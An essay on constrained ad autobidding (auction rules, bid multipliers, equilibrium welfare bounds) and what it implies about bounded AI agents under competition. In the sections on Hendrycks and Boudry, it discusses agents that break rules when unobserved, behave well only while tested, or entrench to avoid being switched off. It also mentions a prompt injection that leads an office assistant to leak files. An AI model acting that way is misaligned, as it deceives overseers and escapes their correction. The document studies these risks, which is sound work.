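# What constrained ad autobidding does and does not show about bounded AI agents in competitive markets

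## Ad auctions and the limits placed on automated bidders

Search engines, social networks and many other websites sell their advertising space by auction. A new auction runs each time someone opens a page that has room for an ad, and it ends too quickly for a person to bid. Advertisers used to leave standing instructions, such as one bid for each group of search keywords, so the same bid went into thousands of auctions that differed a good deal in what they were worth. An autobidder is software that bids for the advertiser and works out a separate bid for each auction as it happens. The advertiser gives it a goal and a few limits. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, note that every major ad platform now offers an autobidder. The company that runs the auction therefore often makes the bids as well as receiving them, although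 third parties also supply autobidders.

If software with a capped budget can survive in a market as competitive as ad auctions, that is some evidence that developers could give general-purpose AI agents (systems that browse, write code and pay for things) limited goals without them losing to agents that have no limits. If ad auctions are a special case, competition may instead favor the agents many safety researchers fear most, those for which more is always better.

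### From a search to a payment

When someone types "running shoes" into Google, the system first collects every ad whose keywords match the search, as Google's *Auction* describes, and then drops the ineligible ones, such as ads aimed at another country. Each remaining ad gets a score, its Ad Rank, and only ads that score high enough may appear. An online shoe shop's autobidder has already estimated how likely this person is to buy, from signals such as device, location and time of day, and bid for a click. According to Google, Ad Rank combines that bid with the quality of the ad and the page behind it, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. A shop with a better ad can therefore rank above one that bids more.

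The price an advertiser pays per click depends on the Ad Rank of the next advertiser below it and on the minimum rank needed to appear. Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives an example with five advertisers, whose Ad Ranks are 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5. Suppose an ad needs a rank of at least 40 to appear above the search results. The advertiser with 80 gets the first place and pays just enough to beat the one with 50. The advertiser with 50 has no eligible rival below it, so it pays just enough to meet the minimum of 40. If the minimum for a place below the results is 8, the advertiser with 30 pays just enough to beat 10, the advertiser with 10 pays just enough to meet the minimum of 8, and the advertiser with 5 does not appear. Each advertiser owes money only when someone clicks its ad. If the click leads to a conversion (the result the advertiser wants, such as a sale or a sign-up), tracking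 software reports it to the platform, and the autobidder uses that data in later predictions.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what it took to beat the runner-up. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If a shop bids $2.00 for a click and its best rival bids $1.50, the shop pays about $1.50 under the second-price rule and $2.00 under the first-price rule. Under the second-price rule, the shop's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so a shop with no spending limits can do no better than bid exactly what the click is worth to it. Auctions with this property are called "truthful". In a first-price auction, a winner that bids its full value gains nothing, so bidders do better to bid somewhat less and risk losing.

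Google's search auction is only roughly second-price. Because it sells several ad positions at once, bidding one's true value is not always the best strategy, and Google says that an advertiser far ahead of its nearest rival may pay extra for the greater certainty of winning. Display ads, the banners and boxes on other companies' websites, have moved to first-price auctions. *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners* (Bigler, 2019) announced the switch for Google's exchange, and by that December Google reported that all of the exchange's traffic was first-price. Buyers there learn after an auction the lowest bid that would have won, which helps them judge how far below their value to bid.

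### The problem an autobidder solves

A single piece of mathematics covers most of the products on sale. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey that Google researchers published in June 2024, write it roughly as follows. Number the auctions in a period 1, 2, 3 and so on up to m. For auction j, let vⱼ be the value of winning it, which in practice is a prediction, such as the chance that showing the ad leads to a sale. Let xⱼ be 1 if the autobidder wins and 0 if it loses, and let pⱼ be what it pays. The autobidder chooses its bids so as to

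maximize the sum over all auctions of (xⱼvⱼ − λpⱼ)

subject to

total payment ≤ B

total value won ≥ τ × total payment.

B is the budget, the most the autobidder may spend in the period. τ (tau) is the cost target, expressed as the average return the advertiser requires per dollar spent. Advertisers see this target in two forms, target ROAS (return on ad spend) and target CPA (a required average cost per conversion). Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* gives the example of a women's shoe store that wants $5 of sales for each $1 of advertising. In that case v is measured in dollars of sales and τ is 5, which the advertiser enters as 500%. For target CPA, if v counts sales, a target of $10 per sale means a tenth of a sale per dollar, so τ is 0.1. Setting τ to zero removes the cost target, and setting B to infinity removes the budget limit.

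The remaining parameter, λ (lambda), sets how much each dollar spent counts against the objective. At λ = 0 payments don't count, and the autobidder is a value maximizer, which maximizes conversions or sales value within its limits. Two plans that win the same sales within those limits rank equally, even if one spends $400 and the other $900. At λ = 1 the autobidder is a profit maximizer, which maximizes the difference between the value it wins and what it pays. (Aggarwal and colleagues use the economists' term, utility maximizer.) Maximizing profit requires a dollar value for each click or sign-up, which many advertisers find hard to give. Google's four main strategies all correspond to λ = 0. Two maximize the number of conversions and two maximize sales value, and one of each pair has a cost target.

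Without B and τ, a value maximizer has no reason to decline any auction at any price, whereas a profit maximizer still turns down a click that costs more than it is worth. In the common ad products, then, only the limits make the software take cost into account, so it could not do its job without them.

### One multiplier for every bid

When the auctions are truthful, the autobidder's problem has a simple solution, even though one limit ties millions of auctions together. The autobidder picks one number k, the bid multiplier, and bids k × vⱼ in each auction j, where vⱼ is the value of winning that auction.

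Suppose the shoe shop faces four kinds of search, with a thousand clicks for sale in each, and rivals' bids fix the prices.

| Search | Chance of a sale per click | Price per click | Cost per sale | Sales from 1,000 clicks | Cost of 1,000 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own name | 10% | $0.50 | $5 | 100 | $500 |
| Wide running shoes | 5% | $0.50 | $10 | 50 | $500 |
| Buy running shoes | 10% | $1.50 | $15 | 100 | $1,500 |
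| Running shoes | 5% | $1.50 | $30 | 50 | $1,500 |

With a budget of $1,000 and no cost target, the best plan is to buy the cheapest sales first until the money runs out. This buys the 150 sales in the top two rows. The autobidder can do this with a multiplier of $12 per expected sale. It bids $1.20 for a click with a 10% chance of a sale and $0.60 for one with a 5% chance, so it wins the first two kinds of search and loses the others. One multiplier is enough to select the auctions worth buying, because a bid of k × vⱼ wins exactly when the cost per unit of value, pⱼ/vⱼ, is below k.

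If the advertiser instead sets a cost target of $10 per sale, with no budget, the autobidder can also buy the third row, for a total of 250 sales at $2,500, an average of exactly $10. To do this it uses a multiplier between $15 and $30, say $20, which means bidding twice its target. It pays $15 apiece for some sales because the $5 sales pull the average down. If the advertiser sets both limits, the $1,000 budget runs out first and the average is $6.67. Such a campaign is budget-limited, meaning that its money runs out while worthwhile auctions remain. Google began to treat these campaigns differently in August 2026, according to its *Changes to target based bid strategies*.

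In general, the multiplier k depends on the shadow prices of the limits. A limit's shadow price is the extra value the autobidder could win if that limit were one dollar looser. Write α for the shadow price of the budget and β for that of the cost target. For a value maximizer, k is then (1 + β/τ) / (α + β). With only a budget, k is 1/α, which is the cost of the last sale the budget can buy. With only a cost target, k is 1/τ + 1/β, which is higher than the target, as in the example. A profit maximizer with a budget bids vⱼ/(1 + α), which equals the full value when the budget is large enough not to matter.

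The shadow prices aren't known in advance, so autobidders estimate them from past data and correct the estimates as they go. In a method by Balseiro and Gur that Aggarwal and colleagues describe, a profit maximizer with a budget starts at α = 0 and compares each payment with B/m, the budget's even share per auction. If the payment is higher, it raises α, which lowers the next bid. If the payment is lower, it reduces α. When every auction's value and price come independently from one fixed distribution, the expected shortfall relative to bidding with full information from the start grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so the loss per auction approaches zero. Later methods come close to this for value maximizers with both limits. The guarantee depends on a steady market. If an adversary picks the values and prices, no method can in general secure any fixed fraction of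 the best result.

The simple rule does not hold in first-price auctions, because the winner pays its own bid. The best bid becomes a nonlinear function of the value and depends on how rivals are likely to bid in that particular auction.

### Four kinds of bound

"Bounded" can mean several things, which are easy to confuse when arguing about bounded agents. A goal may limit the resources an agent uses, the average cost it accepts, how much it seeks, or the part of the world the goal concerns. Autobidders commonly have all of these limits except one on how much they seek.

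The budget limits the bidder's resources, and Google enforces it strictly. According to Google's *About spending limits*, an advertiser with an average daily budget of $10 never pays more than $20 in a day or $304 in a month for most campaigns. If a busy day brings in $23 worth of clicks before the system stops the ads, the advertiser pays $20 and Google covers the other $3.

A limit on average cost is less strict. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* says only that the system "will try" to keep the average at the target. The average can miss the target if rivals raise their bids, if the advertiser changes its website, or if fewer people buy than the software predicted. Some strategies have no cost target and spend the budget to get as many conversions as possible.

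An advertiser ordinarily cannot tell an autobidder to stop at 100 sales. If the budget and cost target leave room, the software bids for the 101st sale as it did for the first. Google's *About Target impression share bidding* describes the nearest thing to an exception, a strategy that lets an advertiser aim for the very top position in, say, 65% of the auctions where that is possible. That goal can be met, but the number of appearances it requires rises with the number of searches, and the advertiser can set it at 100%.

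Advertisers often reach a point where they have enough. A shop with 100 items in stock has little use for a 101st order. In the model of Feng and colleagues, an advertiser may value each extra click less and mind each extra dollar spent more, but the autobidder receives only a budget and a maximum bid. The advertiser therefore has to express "enough" as a sum of money, and the software has no representation of the preference behind it. Even so, once no advertiser can gain by changing its own instructions, the market achieves at least half of the highest possible liquid welfare, which is the total that advertisers would be willing to pay for what they receive. If advertisers can set maximum bids but no budgets, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

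Scope is the bound that people notice least, perhaps because it comes mostly from the design of the product. An autobidder works for one campaign, or for a group of campaigns that the advertiser has pooled, and counts only the kinds of conversion the advertiser has selected. It does not count telephone sales that nobody reports to the platform, or anything that happens after auction m.

### The inference from autobidders to bounded agents

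The argument that the success of autobidders tells us something about AI agents has three steps:

1. Autobidders have bounded objectives.
2. They compete with other bidders for the same ad space.
3. They have lasted, and advertisers have come to rely on them more.

If all three hold, a bounded objective does not by itself make an agent fail in a competitive market. This conclusion is modest, since one lasting example is enough to refute the claim that bounded agents always lose, but each step is weaker than it looks. An autobidder maximizes as hard as it can within its limits, so its survival is poor evidence about agents that stop when they have enough. Its rivals mostly have budgets and cost targets too, so outlasting them does not show that it could outlast a bidder with no limits. Whether an autobidder lasts also depends on its advertiser, who bears the losses from bad bids and may go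 bankrupt, switch the autobidder off, or give it a new budget.

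## The case that automated bidders show bounded agents can survive competition

Defenders of bounded agents can argue that automated bidders have kept their limits under strong competition because their owners want those limits. A bidder competes in thousands of auctions a day, often against software as good as its own, and its mistakes lose money almost at once. An advertiser that thought the limits were losing it business could loosen them the same day, yet the limits remain. On this view, advertisers will trust a program with their money only if they know roughly what it can do with it. Owners and their agents compete as a unit, so an owner with a dependable bounded agent may do better than one whose agent goes further than anybody wanted. If the same holds for general-purpose agents, the pressure to remove limits is weaker than many safety researchers fear.

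Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. Auction theorists have proved results about constrained bidders without drawing conclusions about AI agents in general, and AI safety writers who defend bounded agents have mostly not discussed ads. The case must therefore draw on both groups' work, some of which fits the argument better than the rest.

### How far automated bidding has spread

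The most detailed public figures are in Adalysis' *What's the most popular Google Ads bid strategy?* (2025), a study of 16,825 search campaigns by a company that sells software for managing Google ads. Among ordinary campaigns that recorded conversions, the most common strategy by far was Max Conversions, which has a budget but no cost target, followed by Target CPA. Another 15% of campaigns bought as many clicks as their budgets allowed, and only 9% used manual bids. That 9% includes some campaigns where the advertiser's own software sets the bids, which Google records as manual.

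Larger campaigns tend to have more limits. Most of the Max Conversions campaigns spend a few thousand dollars and get fewer than ten conversions a month. Among campaigns with more than 1,000 conversions a month, over half use target CPA. Among brand campaigns, which bid on searches for the advertiser's own name, 60% use target CPA and another 20% use target ROAS. Adalysis's explanation is that a cost target needs a steady supply of conversion data, which small campaigns don't have, so the pattern may not be evidence that limits help campaigns succeed.

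These numbers count campaigns rather than spending, and a software vendor's data may not be typical of advertisers in general. Reliable figures for the share of ad spending that autobidders control don't seem to be public. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls autobidding the prevalent way to manage campaigns and cites an estimate that advertisers bought over 90% of digital display ads "programmatically" in 2025. But programmatic buying includes any purchase handled by software, which is much broader than bidding toward a goal within limits.

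Google reports rapid growth in the number of advertisers using its automated ad products. In Performance Max campaigns, Google's software bids and chooses where among Google's services the ads appear. Performance Max had four million advertisers in April 2026, up from one million a year earlier, according to AdExchanger's *Google Touts Its AI Ad Tech Adoption And New AI Max Features* (2026). AI Max, a newer product for search ads, had reached half a million advertisers by July, according to PPC Land's (2026) report on the earnings call of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

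Not all of this growth reflects what advertisers prefer. Google announced that from September 2026 it would automatically move several older kinds of search campaign to AI Max. It also decides how its software applies advertisers' limits, and it changed this for budget-limited campaigns in August 2026. The figures are good evidence that bounded bidders are widespread in Google's auctions, but weaker evidence that they became widespread by outcompeting other kinds of bidder.

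### Why constrained bidders can share a market

If every bidder uses an autobidder, prices might never settle. Each bidder's best multiplier depends on prices, and the other bidders' multipliers set those prices. For example, one shop might raise its bids to use up its budget, which pushes a rival over its cost target. The rival then lowers its bids, prices fall, and the first shop has money left over, so it raises its bids again.

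Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, proved that at least one equilibrium exists, meaning a set of bids where no bidder can win more value by changing only its own bids while staying within its limits. The proof uses a hypothetical rule that adjusts all bidders' shadow prices at once, raising the shadow price of any limit that is broken and lowering that of any limit with room to spare. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of shadow prices unchanged. At those prices, each limit either binds exactly or has a shadow price of zero, and each bidder's bids are the best available to it.

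The rule is continuous only if a small change in a bid causes a small change in what the bidder wins. The proof therefore assumes that values are spread smoothly, with no block of identical auctions that a bidder would win all at once by bidding a cent more. Later work, described in the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, removed this assumption by specifying how tied bidders share an ad.

The 2019 paper also puts a floor under the market's performance. At equilibrium, the total value that advertisers get is at least half of what a central planner could achieve by handing out the ads directly, with no regard for prices or for whether any particular advertiser was satisfied. (The measure is again liquid welfare.)

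The reasoning is short if the bidders have cost targets and no budgets. An ad's value to a bidder is the most the bidder would pay for it at its target. As the shoe shop's example showed, a bidder with a cost target bids at least that much. If the planner would have given an ad to a different bidder, the winner had to outbid that bidder, and so paid at least what the ad was worth to it. The planner's value from all such ads is therefore at most the bidders' total payments, which the cost targets keep from exceeding the total value the bidders won. The rest of the planner's value comes from ads that go to the same bidder either way, and the market's total already includes it. The planner can thus do at most twice as well as the market.

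This proof depends on the limits, since a value maximizer without them could outbid everyone for ads that are nearly worthless to it. That dependence appeals to someone defending bounded agents, because in this market the limits help make the outcome tolerable.

The floor of one half also can't be raised. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta show this with an example, roughly restated here in dollars, that has two advertisers and two ads. Each advertiser has a cost target that limits its total payment to the value it wins.

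| Ad | Worth to shop A | Worth to shop B |
|---|---|---|
| First ad | $11 | $100 |
| Second ad | $90 | $0 |

The planner gives the first ad to B and the second to A, for a total value of $190. In the auction, A has no competition for the second ad and gets it for free, which leaves $90 of slack under its cost target. A's autobidder uses that slack to bid on the first ad, which is worth $11 to A. With a multiplier of 11, it bids $121, beats B's bid of $100, and pays $100. A has now won $101 of value for $100, which is within its target. B would have to pay $121 to win an ad worth $100 to it, so it can't outbid A without missing its own target. Neither bidder can improve its result, and the market produces $101 of a possible $190. With more extreme numbers, that fraction can get arbitrarily close to one half.

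So the guarantee protects the total, not the individual bidder, and a bounded bidder can be in equilibrium without doing its owner much good. B keeps within its limits and wins nothing. A's autobidder follows its instructions, yet A's owner ends up $1 ahead when leaving the first ad alone would have put it $90 ahead.

Theorists have since extended the guarantee to auctions closer to the real ones. Dütting and colleagues studied two pricing rules for shopping auctions, where one retailer can win several places on the same page with different products. Under the first rule, which Google and Microsoft's Bing use for search ads, each ad pays the next-highest bid from a different advertiser. Under the second, which Facebook uses, each advertiser pays for the loss its presence causes the others. An equilibrium always exists under both rules, and the floor is one half, provided that each advertiser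 applies a single multiplier to all its products. If advertisers can set their bids more freely, there is no floor under the first rule.

According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, first-price auctions also have a floor of one half when bidders have only cost targets. Adding budgets can lower the floor to 1/n with n bidders, but it returns to one half if no single ad is worth more to a bidder than that bidder's whole budget. This condition is easy to meet when ads cost a dollar or two.

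The survey's most directly relevant result for AI agents concerns mixed markets. When value maximizers and profit maximizers compete in the same first-price auctions, a planner can achieve at most about 2.188 times the market's total value, so the market's guaranteed share of the planner's total falls only from 50% to about 46%. A profit maximizer resembles an unbounded agent in that more profit is always better for it, but it still refuses to pay more than an ad is worth. Because the theorem measures total value, it doesn't show which kind of bidder gets richer, and the model doesn't let bidders use one month's winnings to outbid rivals the next.

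### Markets that never settle

Real autobidders adjust their multipliers as results come in rather than calculating an equilibrium in advance, and they may never reach one. Aggarwal and colleagues describe work by Paes Leme and others in which two bidders have two stable equilibria, and their starting multipliers determine which one they reach. With three bidders, the multipliers can cycle forever even though an equilibrium exists. Paes Leme's group also showed that autobidders can be arranged to reproduce a computer's logic gates, which suggests that a large market of them could behave in very complicated ways. Other researchers have proved convergence, but only under conditions such as a strict relationship between the bidders' multipliers and their expected spending.

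This matters less for the coexistence argument because the guarantee of one half does not require the market to settle. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that when profit maximizers with budgets all adjust their bids by Balseiro and Gur's method, total value over the whole run is at least half the best possible, even if the bids never settle. Lucier and colleagues proved a similar result for value maximizers with both a budget and a cost target.

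The guarantee is only half of the best possible welfare. In *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) call this factor of two "hardly reassuring", given that world spending on advertising passed $1 trillion in 2024. They also prove that finding an equilibrium even slightly better than the guaranteed minimum is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, then, no efficient method can always steer the bidders to a good equilibrium where one exists.

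Waste on this scale is compatible with bounded bidders coexisting, but it leaves value that someone else could capture. Apart from the mixed case, the theorems cover markets where all bidders are constrained value maximizers or all are constrained profit maximizers. Showing that bounded bidders can survive an unbounded newcomer therefore needs a different kind of argument.

### Predictable partners

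One such argument, which has circulated in online discussions of AI safety, is about trust between trading partners. In it, a manufacturer chooses between two AI agents as suppliers. The first has several separate goals, such as having enough cash for the month, enough stock in the warehouse and machines in working order. It acts on each goal when something runs short and stops when the shortage is over. Such an agent is called homeostatic, by analogy with how a body keeps its temperature steady. The second agent tries to get as much as possible of one thing and never has enough.

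Either supplier might break a contract. But the manufacturer can guess when the first one will: when it is short of cash, say, and someone else offers more for the same parts. It can write the contract with that in mind, or keep an eye on the supplier's finances. To predict the second supplier, it would have to understand the agent's plans for the whole of the future, because a slight gain in the distant future could outweigh decades of good relations. The satiable agent is therefore the safer choice for a long contract. If enough others reason in the same way, it gets more business, and having limits becomes a competitive advantage. (Critics reply that a maximizer could behave like a steady partner until a rare chance to cheat came along.)

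The argument is plausible for agents that deal repeatedly with the same partners and can choose them, but autobidders offer little evidence for it. The argument depends on agents that can have enough of what they seek, and an autobidder never has enough conversions. An ad auction also doesn't let anyone pick a trustworthy bidder. The platform ranks the ads, and a rival's record of keeping its word doesn't affect the price.

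Predictability does matter between advertising software and its owner. For most campaigns, a shop knows in advance the most it will pay in a month, which probably makes it more willing to let software do the bidding. But that predictability comes from a spending cap, and an autobidder is a maximizer with a spending cap.

### Restricted actions

Another defense of bounded agents answers a well-known argument in AI safety. A useful agent shouldn't be exploitable, meaning that nobody should be able to lead it through a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together leave it certainly worse off. Under standard assumptions, an agent that avoids such losses behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some numerical score, its utility function. Pessimists infer that capable agents will grab resources without limit and respect no rules.

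The inference fails because the score can depend on what the agent does and on what has happened before, instead of measuring the state of the whole world. For example, a stock-trading program could score a point for making the trade a ruthless profit-seeker would make or, if that trade would be illegal, for making no trade. This program would maximize its score as consistently as the profit-seeker does, and would give up only the profit from breaking the law.

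An agent may also have a goal that concerns only a small part of the world. A chess engine plays as strongly as it can, and far better than any human, but it chooses only among legal moves, so it never tries to win by breaking into its opponent's computer.

Proponents of this defense think such restrictions only slightly reduce performance outside games for agents of roughly human ability. A programming agent that cares only about the quality of its code should write code about as good as one that also has goals for the wider world. Companies also have reasons to prefer the restricted agent. An agent with free access to a firm's accounts and servers can do a great deal of damage by mistake. Managers limit what human subordinates may do, even those who share the firm's aims, because they don't trust every subordinate's judgment.

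Restrictions make training harder because feedback about actions comes more slowly than feedback about results. A trading firm sees its profit or loss every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One workaround is to train an unrestricted agent, then train a second one to copy it except where the first breaks the rules. On a crude estimate, this doubles the cost of training, which is a large but surmountable disadvantage.

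Proponents concede that the argument weakens as AI gets closer to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of any human. An unrestricted agent at that level might be too dangerous to train, even if the purpose is only to make a safer copy of it. Owners who consider themselves responsible may give their agents broader tasks and more authority. And companies that believe they are in a race for superintelligence may decide restrictions aren't worth the delay.

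Autobidders support this argument better than they support the other general arguments for bounded agents. An autobidder is much like the chess engine. It can only place bids, but it does so faster and in finer detail than a person could. But its restrictions barely hurt its performance, because bidding is nearly the whole job. The argument needs evidence from work in which a forbidden action would have really helped, and ad auctions provide very little.

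### Building systems from bounded parts

The arguments so far suggest that agents with limits might survive competition. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes such limits as a design principle. Developers would build large AI systems from many specialized agents and deliberately restrict each agent's capabilities, permissions and resources.

Their notion of a bound covers more than limited goals. They call an agent bounded if some constraint on its information, design, resources or available actions keeps it from achieving a given set of goals perfectly or without cost. A pocket calculator, for example, is as good as it could be at arithmetic but useless for proving theorems. Bounds can be hard, such as a fixed allowance of computing time or a ban on outside communication, or soft, such as a training penalty for causing large side effects.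 An autobidder has hard bounds on its actions and budget, plus a cost target that it may miss.

A single AI office assistant that can read a company's private files, browse untrusted websites and send messages to outsiders is a serious security risk, because instructions hidden on a web page could induce it to send the files away. Hyland and colleagues propose dividing these powers among several agents, with set rules for what passes between them and a record of every exchange. The agent that assigns the tasks needs limits too, because giving it access to everything would recreate a single agent with all the powers the designers meant to separate.

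Their economic argument is the most relevant to competition. Sending a simple task to a large general model is wasteful when a small specialist would do. They point to the division of labor in human economies and the energy savings that came with multicellular life, and they expect similar specialization wherever selection acts on users of scarce resources. As demand for computing outgrows supply, bounded agents would spread because they are cheap to run.

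Hyland and colleagues accept that bounded systems have less general capability for a given amount of computing, but think the gain in safety more than justifies this loss. They acknowledge that the overhead of coordinating specialists can exceed the savings, that open-ended research and strategic planning may be hard to divide up, and that the skills that make an agent useful may also make it dangerous. Their position paper includes no experiment in which bounded systems compete against a general agent. A company that values safety less than Hyland and colleagues do could choose the general agent.

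The ad market is arguably the largest working example of something like the design Hyland and colleagues propose. Millions of narrow agents with different owners interact through a fixed interface, each with its own budget, and the platform records what they do. The market supports the claim that such systems can work at scale, but it also bears out an objection Hyland and colleagues raise themselves, that a system of simple agents may be harder to predict than a single model. In Paes Leme's study, three bidders with one multiplier each were enough to produce cycles.

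## The case that competition strips limits away

A limit on an agent rules out some actions. When one of those actions would have been useful, an agent without the limit does better, and the rest of the time it does no worse. Companies copy competitors that are beating them, so agents with fewer limits spread. This can happen even if no company wants agents without limits, because each one only has to loosen its own agent's limits a little whenever a competitor pulls ahead.

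People who argue that competition strips limits away usually have in mind AI systems far more capable than an autobidder. But autobidders compete hard and have kept their limits, and anyone who makes this argument has to explain why.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, puts the argument in Darwinian terms. He takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection:

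1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: individuals with some traits leave more copies than individuals with others.

None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three. Companies want different agents for different jobs. They build new agents by adapting old ones or imitating a rival's, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse earlier designs and data. Cheaper or more accurate agents attract more users and are imitated more often.

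Ad auctions fit the conditions less neatly. Campaigns vary in their strategies, budgets and targets, but a platform's own autobidder serves many of them, so much of the variation is in the settings. Advertisers keep settings that worked, which is a kind of retention. The third condition is doubtful, because a profitable campaign gets a bigger budget only if its advertiser decides to give it one, and winning an auction doesn't by itself produce more autobidders of the same kind.

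Even where all three conditions hold, selection can be too weak to matter. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that Darwinian reasoning doesn't depend on biology, splits the change in a trait into two parts:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between the copies and the original. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures change during copying.

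Suppose half of a population of agents never break the law and half break it when they can get away with it. Let z be 0 for the strict agents and 1 for the loose ones. If strict agents leave 0.8 copies each and loose agents leave 1.2, the selection term is 0.1, and the loose share rises from 50% to 60% in one generation. After five generations it is 88%. But if owners restore the strict rule in one in six copies of loose agents, the other term is −0.1 and the share stays at 50%. Fairly modest correction can therefore preserve a limit, as long as somebody keeps correcting the copies.

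Hendrycks expects the correction to be too weak and the selection term to favor agents that gain resources and influence. His main reason is that looser limits leave an agent more options. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent told "don't break the law" can do, and can also take some profitable actions that are illegal. Influence and money also help an agent with almost any task, so agents that acquire them will tend to please their users and spread. And an agent that has become embedded in a firm's daily operations is harder to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help the agent spread to the detriment of others, whether or not the agent intends it.

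The people in charge loosen the limits themselves. In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company gives an AI detailed descriptions of the targeted ads it wants. After a year of good results, the company may find it more efficient just to ask for a new campaign. Over time, he suggests, companies will let agents with such open-ended tasks spend money, direct other AIs and make staffing decisions. Ad products have moved partly in this direction. Google's Performance Max chooses where ads appear as well as how much to bid for them, but the advertiser still sets the budget.

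Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself several games and played them better, but people couldn't inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models are more general still, and their developers didn't foresee some of their abilities. This is decent evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence about spending caps, which require little sacrifice from a developer and don't depend on anyone understanding how the software works.

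### Breeding or natural selection

Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, describes a reply to Hendrycks that he wrote with Simon Friederich. They argue that AI development is more like animal domestication, because human designers decide which systems "reproduce" and choose friendly and obedient ones.

Hendrycks had anticipated something like this. He thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters little when the breeders are also competing, because they will choose whatever keeps them in business. He also doubts that people can select against traits they can't see. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, and a capable agent might likewise behave well only while someone was checking.

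The same dispute has since come up in Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, which reports that three authors who had warned about "evolvable AI" objected that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behavior alone. Boudry answers that breeders did exactly that for thousands of years, with no idea how a dog's genes worked. That is a fair point about dogs, which don't know when a breeder is assessing them, but the argument is weaker for agents that can tell when they are being tested. It is strong for autobidders, since an advertiser can check the bill.

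Hendrycks does not, however, expect the winner to be an agent obsessed with one thing. He says an AI that wanted only paperclips would do badly among AIs without that obsession, and an agent that hoards power for itself may lose to one that shares its resources with offspring or allies. Selection favors whatever spreads, and sometimes an agent spreads better by limiting what it takes for itself. His argument is therefore mostly a reason to doubt that competition will preserve limits on how agents pursue their goals, such as laws, honesty and off switches. It gives less reason to expect that agents will always want more.

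### Values that only grow

In *Can goodness compete?*, a public talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it might not be enough for AI systems to pursue exactly the goals people give them, even though people with decent goals could then own agents as ruthlessly efficient as anyone else's.

Carlsmith separates labor from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children don't need to be good at fighting themselves. Likewise, humans might stop being competitive workers while human values still did fine, with AIs working on their behalf. Whether that would succeed depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Carlsmith takes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain resources and then spend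 the resources on something better.

A pair of shops can show how this works. Each starts with $1,000 for advertising, and every dollar of ads brings back $1.10 within the month. One owner puts everything back into ads, while the other takes half of each month's gain home. After two years the first has about $9,850 to spend and the second about $3,225, so the first buys three quarters of the pair's ads. The second owner could have kept up by reinvesting everything and enjoying the money later, which is strategy stealing. (In a real auction the gap would be smaller, because a growing shop runs out of cheap sales and has to pay more for each extra one.)

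The copying fails if the rival will do something the good agent won't. Carlsmith's extreme case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In a race to settle the universe, it might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even making paperclips, would be reluctant to match that. More ordinary handicaps include rules against lying and stealing, the need to protect fragile humans, and stopping to reflect on whether a plan is a good idea.

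Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from ordinary destructive competition. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they could gain from an agreement. An agent that values consumption for its own sake has no such reason to agree. The remaining remedy is to restrict the competition itself, for instance by banning the creation of such agents or capping their growth. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, and the prospect frightens him because whoever has the power to suppress competitors can also become a tyrant or halt progress.

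Carlsmith is open about how much the argument assumes. The strategy-stealing assumption is false if even one possible set of values has an advantage, and he admits that being free to pick the rival is a bit of a cheat, because the actual process that produces competitors may never produce locusts. He also doesn't think that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

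A cost target is a handicap of the kind Carlsmith describes, since it stops an autobidder from copying a rival that overpays. But the rival may not gain anything by overpaying. In Carlsmith's examples, the ruthless agent ends up with more resources for the next round, whereas an autobidder that overpays for sales leaves its owner with less money.

One questioner at the talk suggested that markets reward goodness because firms have to compete to satisfy people. Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy whoever has the money. Advertisers currently have the money, which may be enough to explain why ad software respects the limits they set.

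### Agents that change their own goals

Agents might also give up their limits themselves, without waiting for a rival to replace them. AI theorists generally expect an agent to protect its goals, since a paperclip maximizer that became a thumbtack maximizer would make fewer paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, look for exceptions. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with general abilities at least comparable to a human's. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.)

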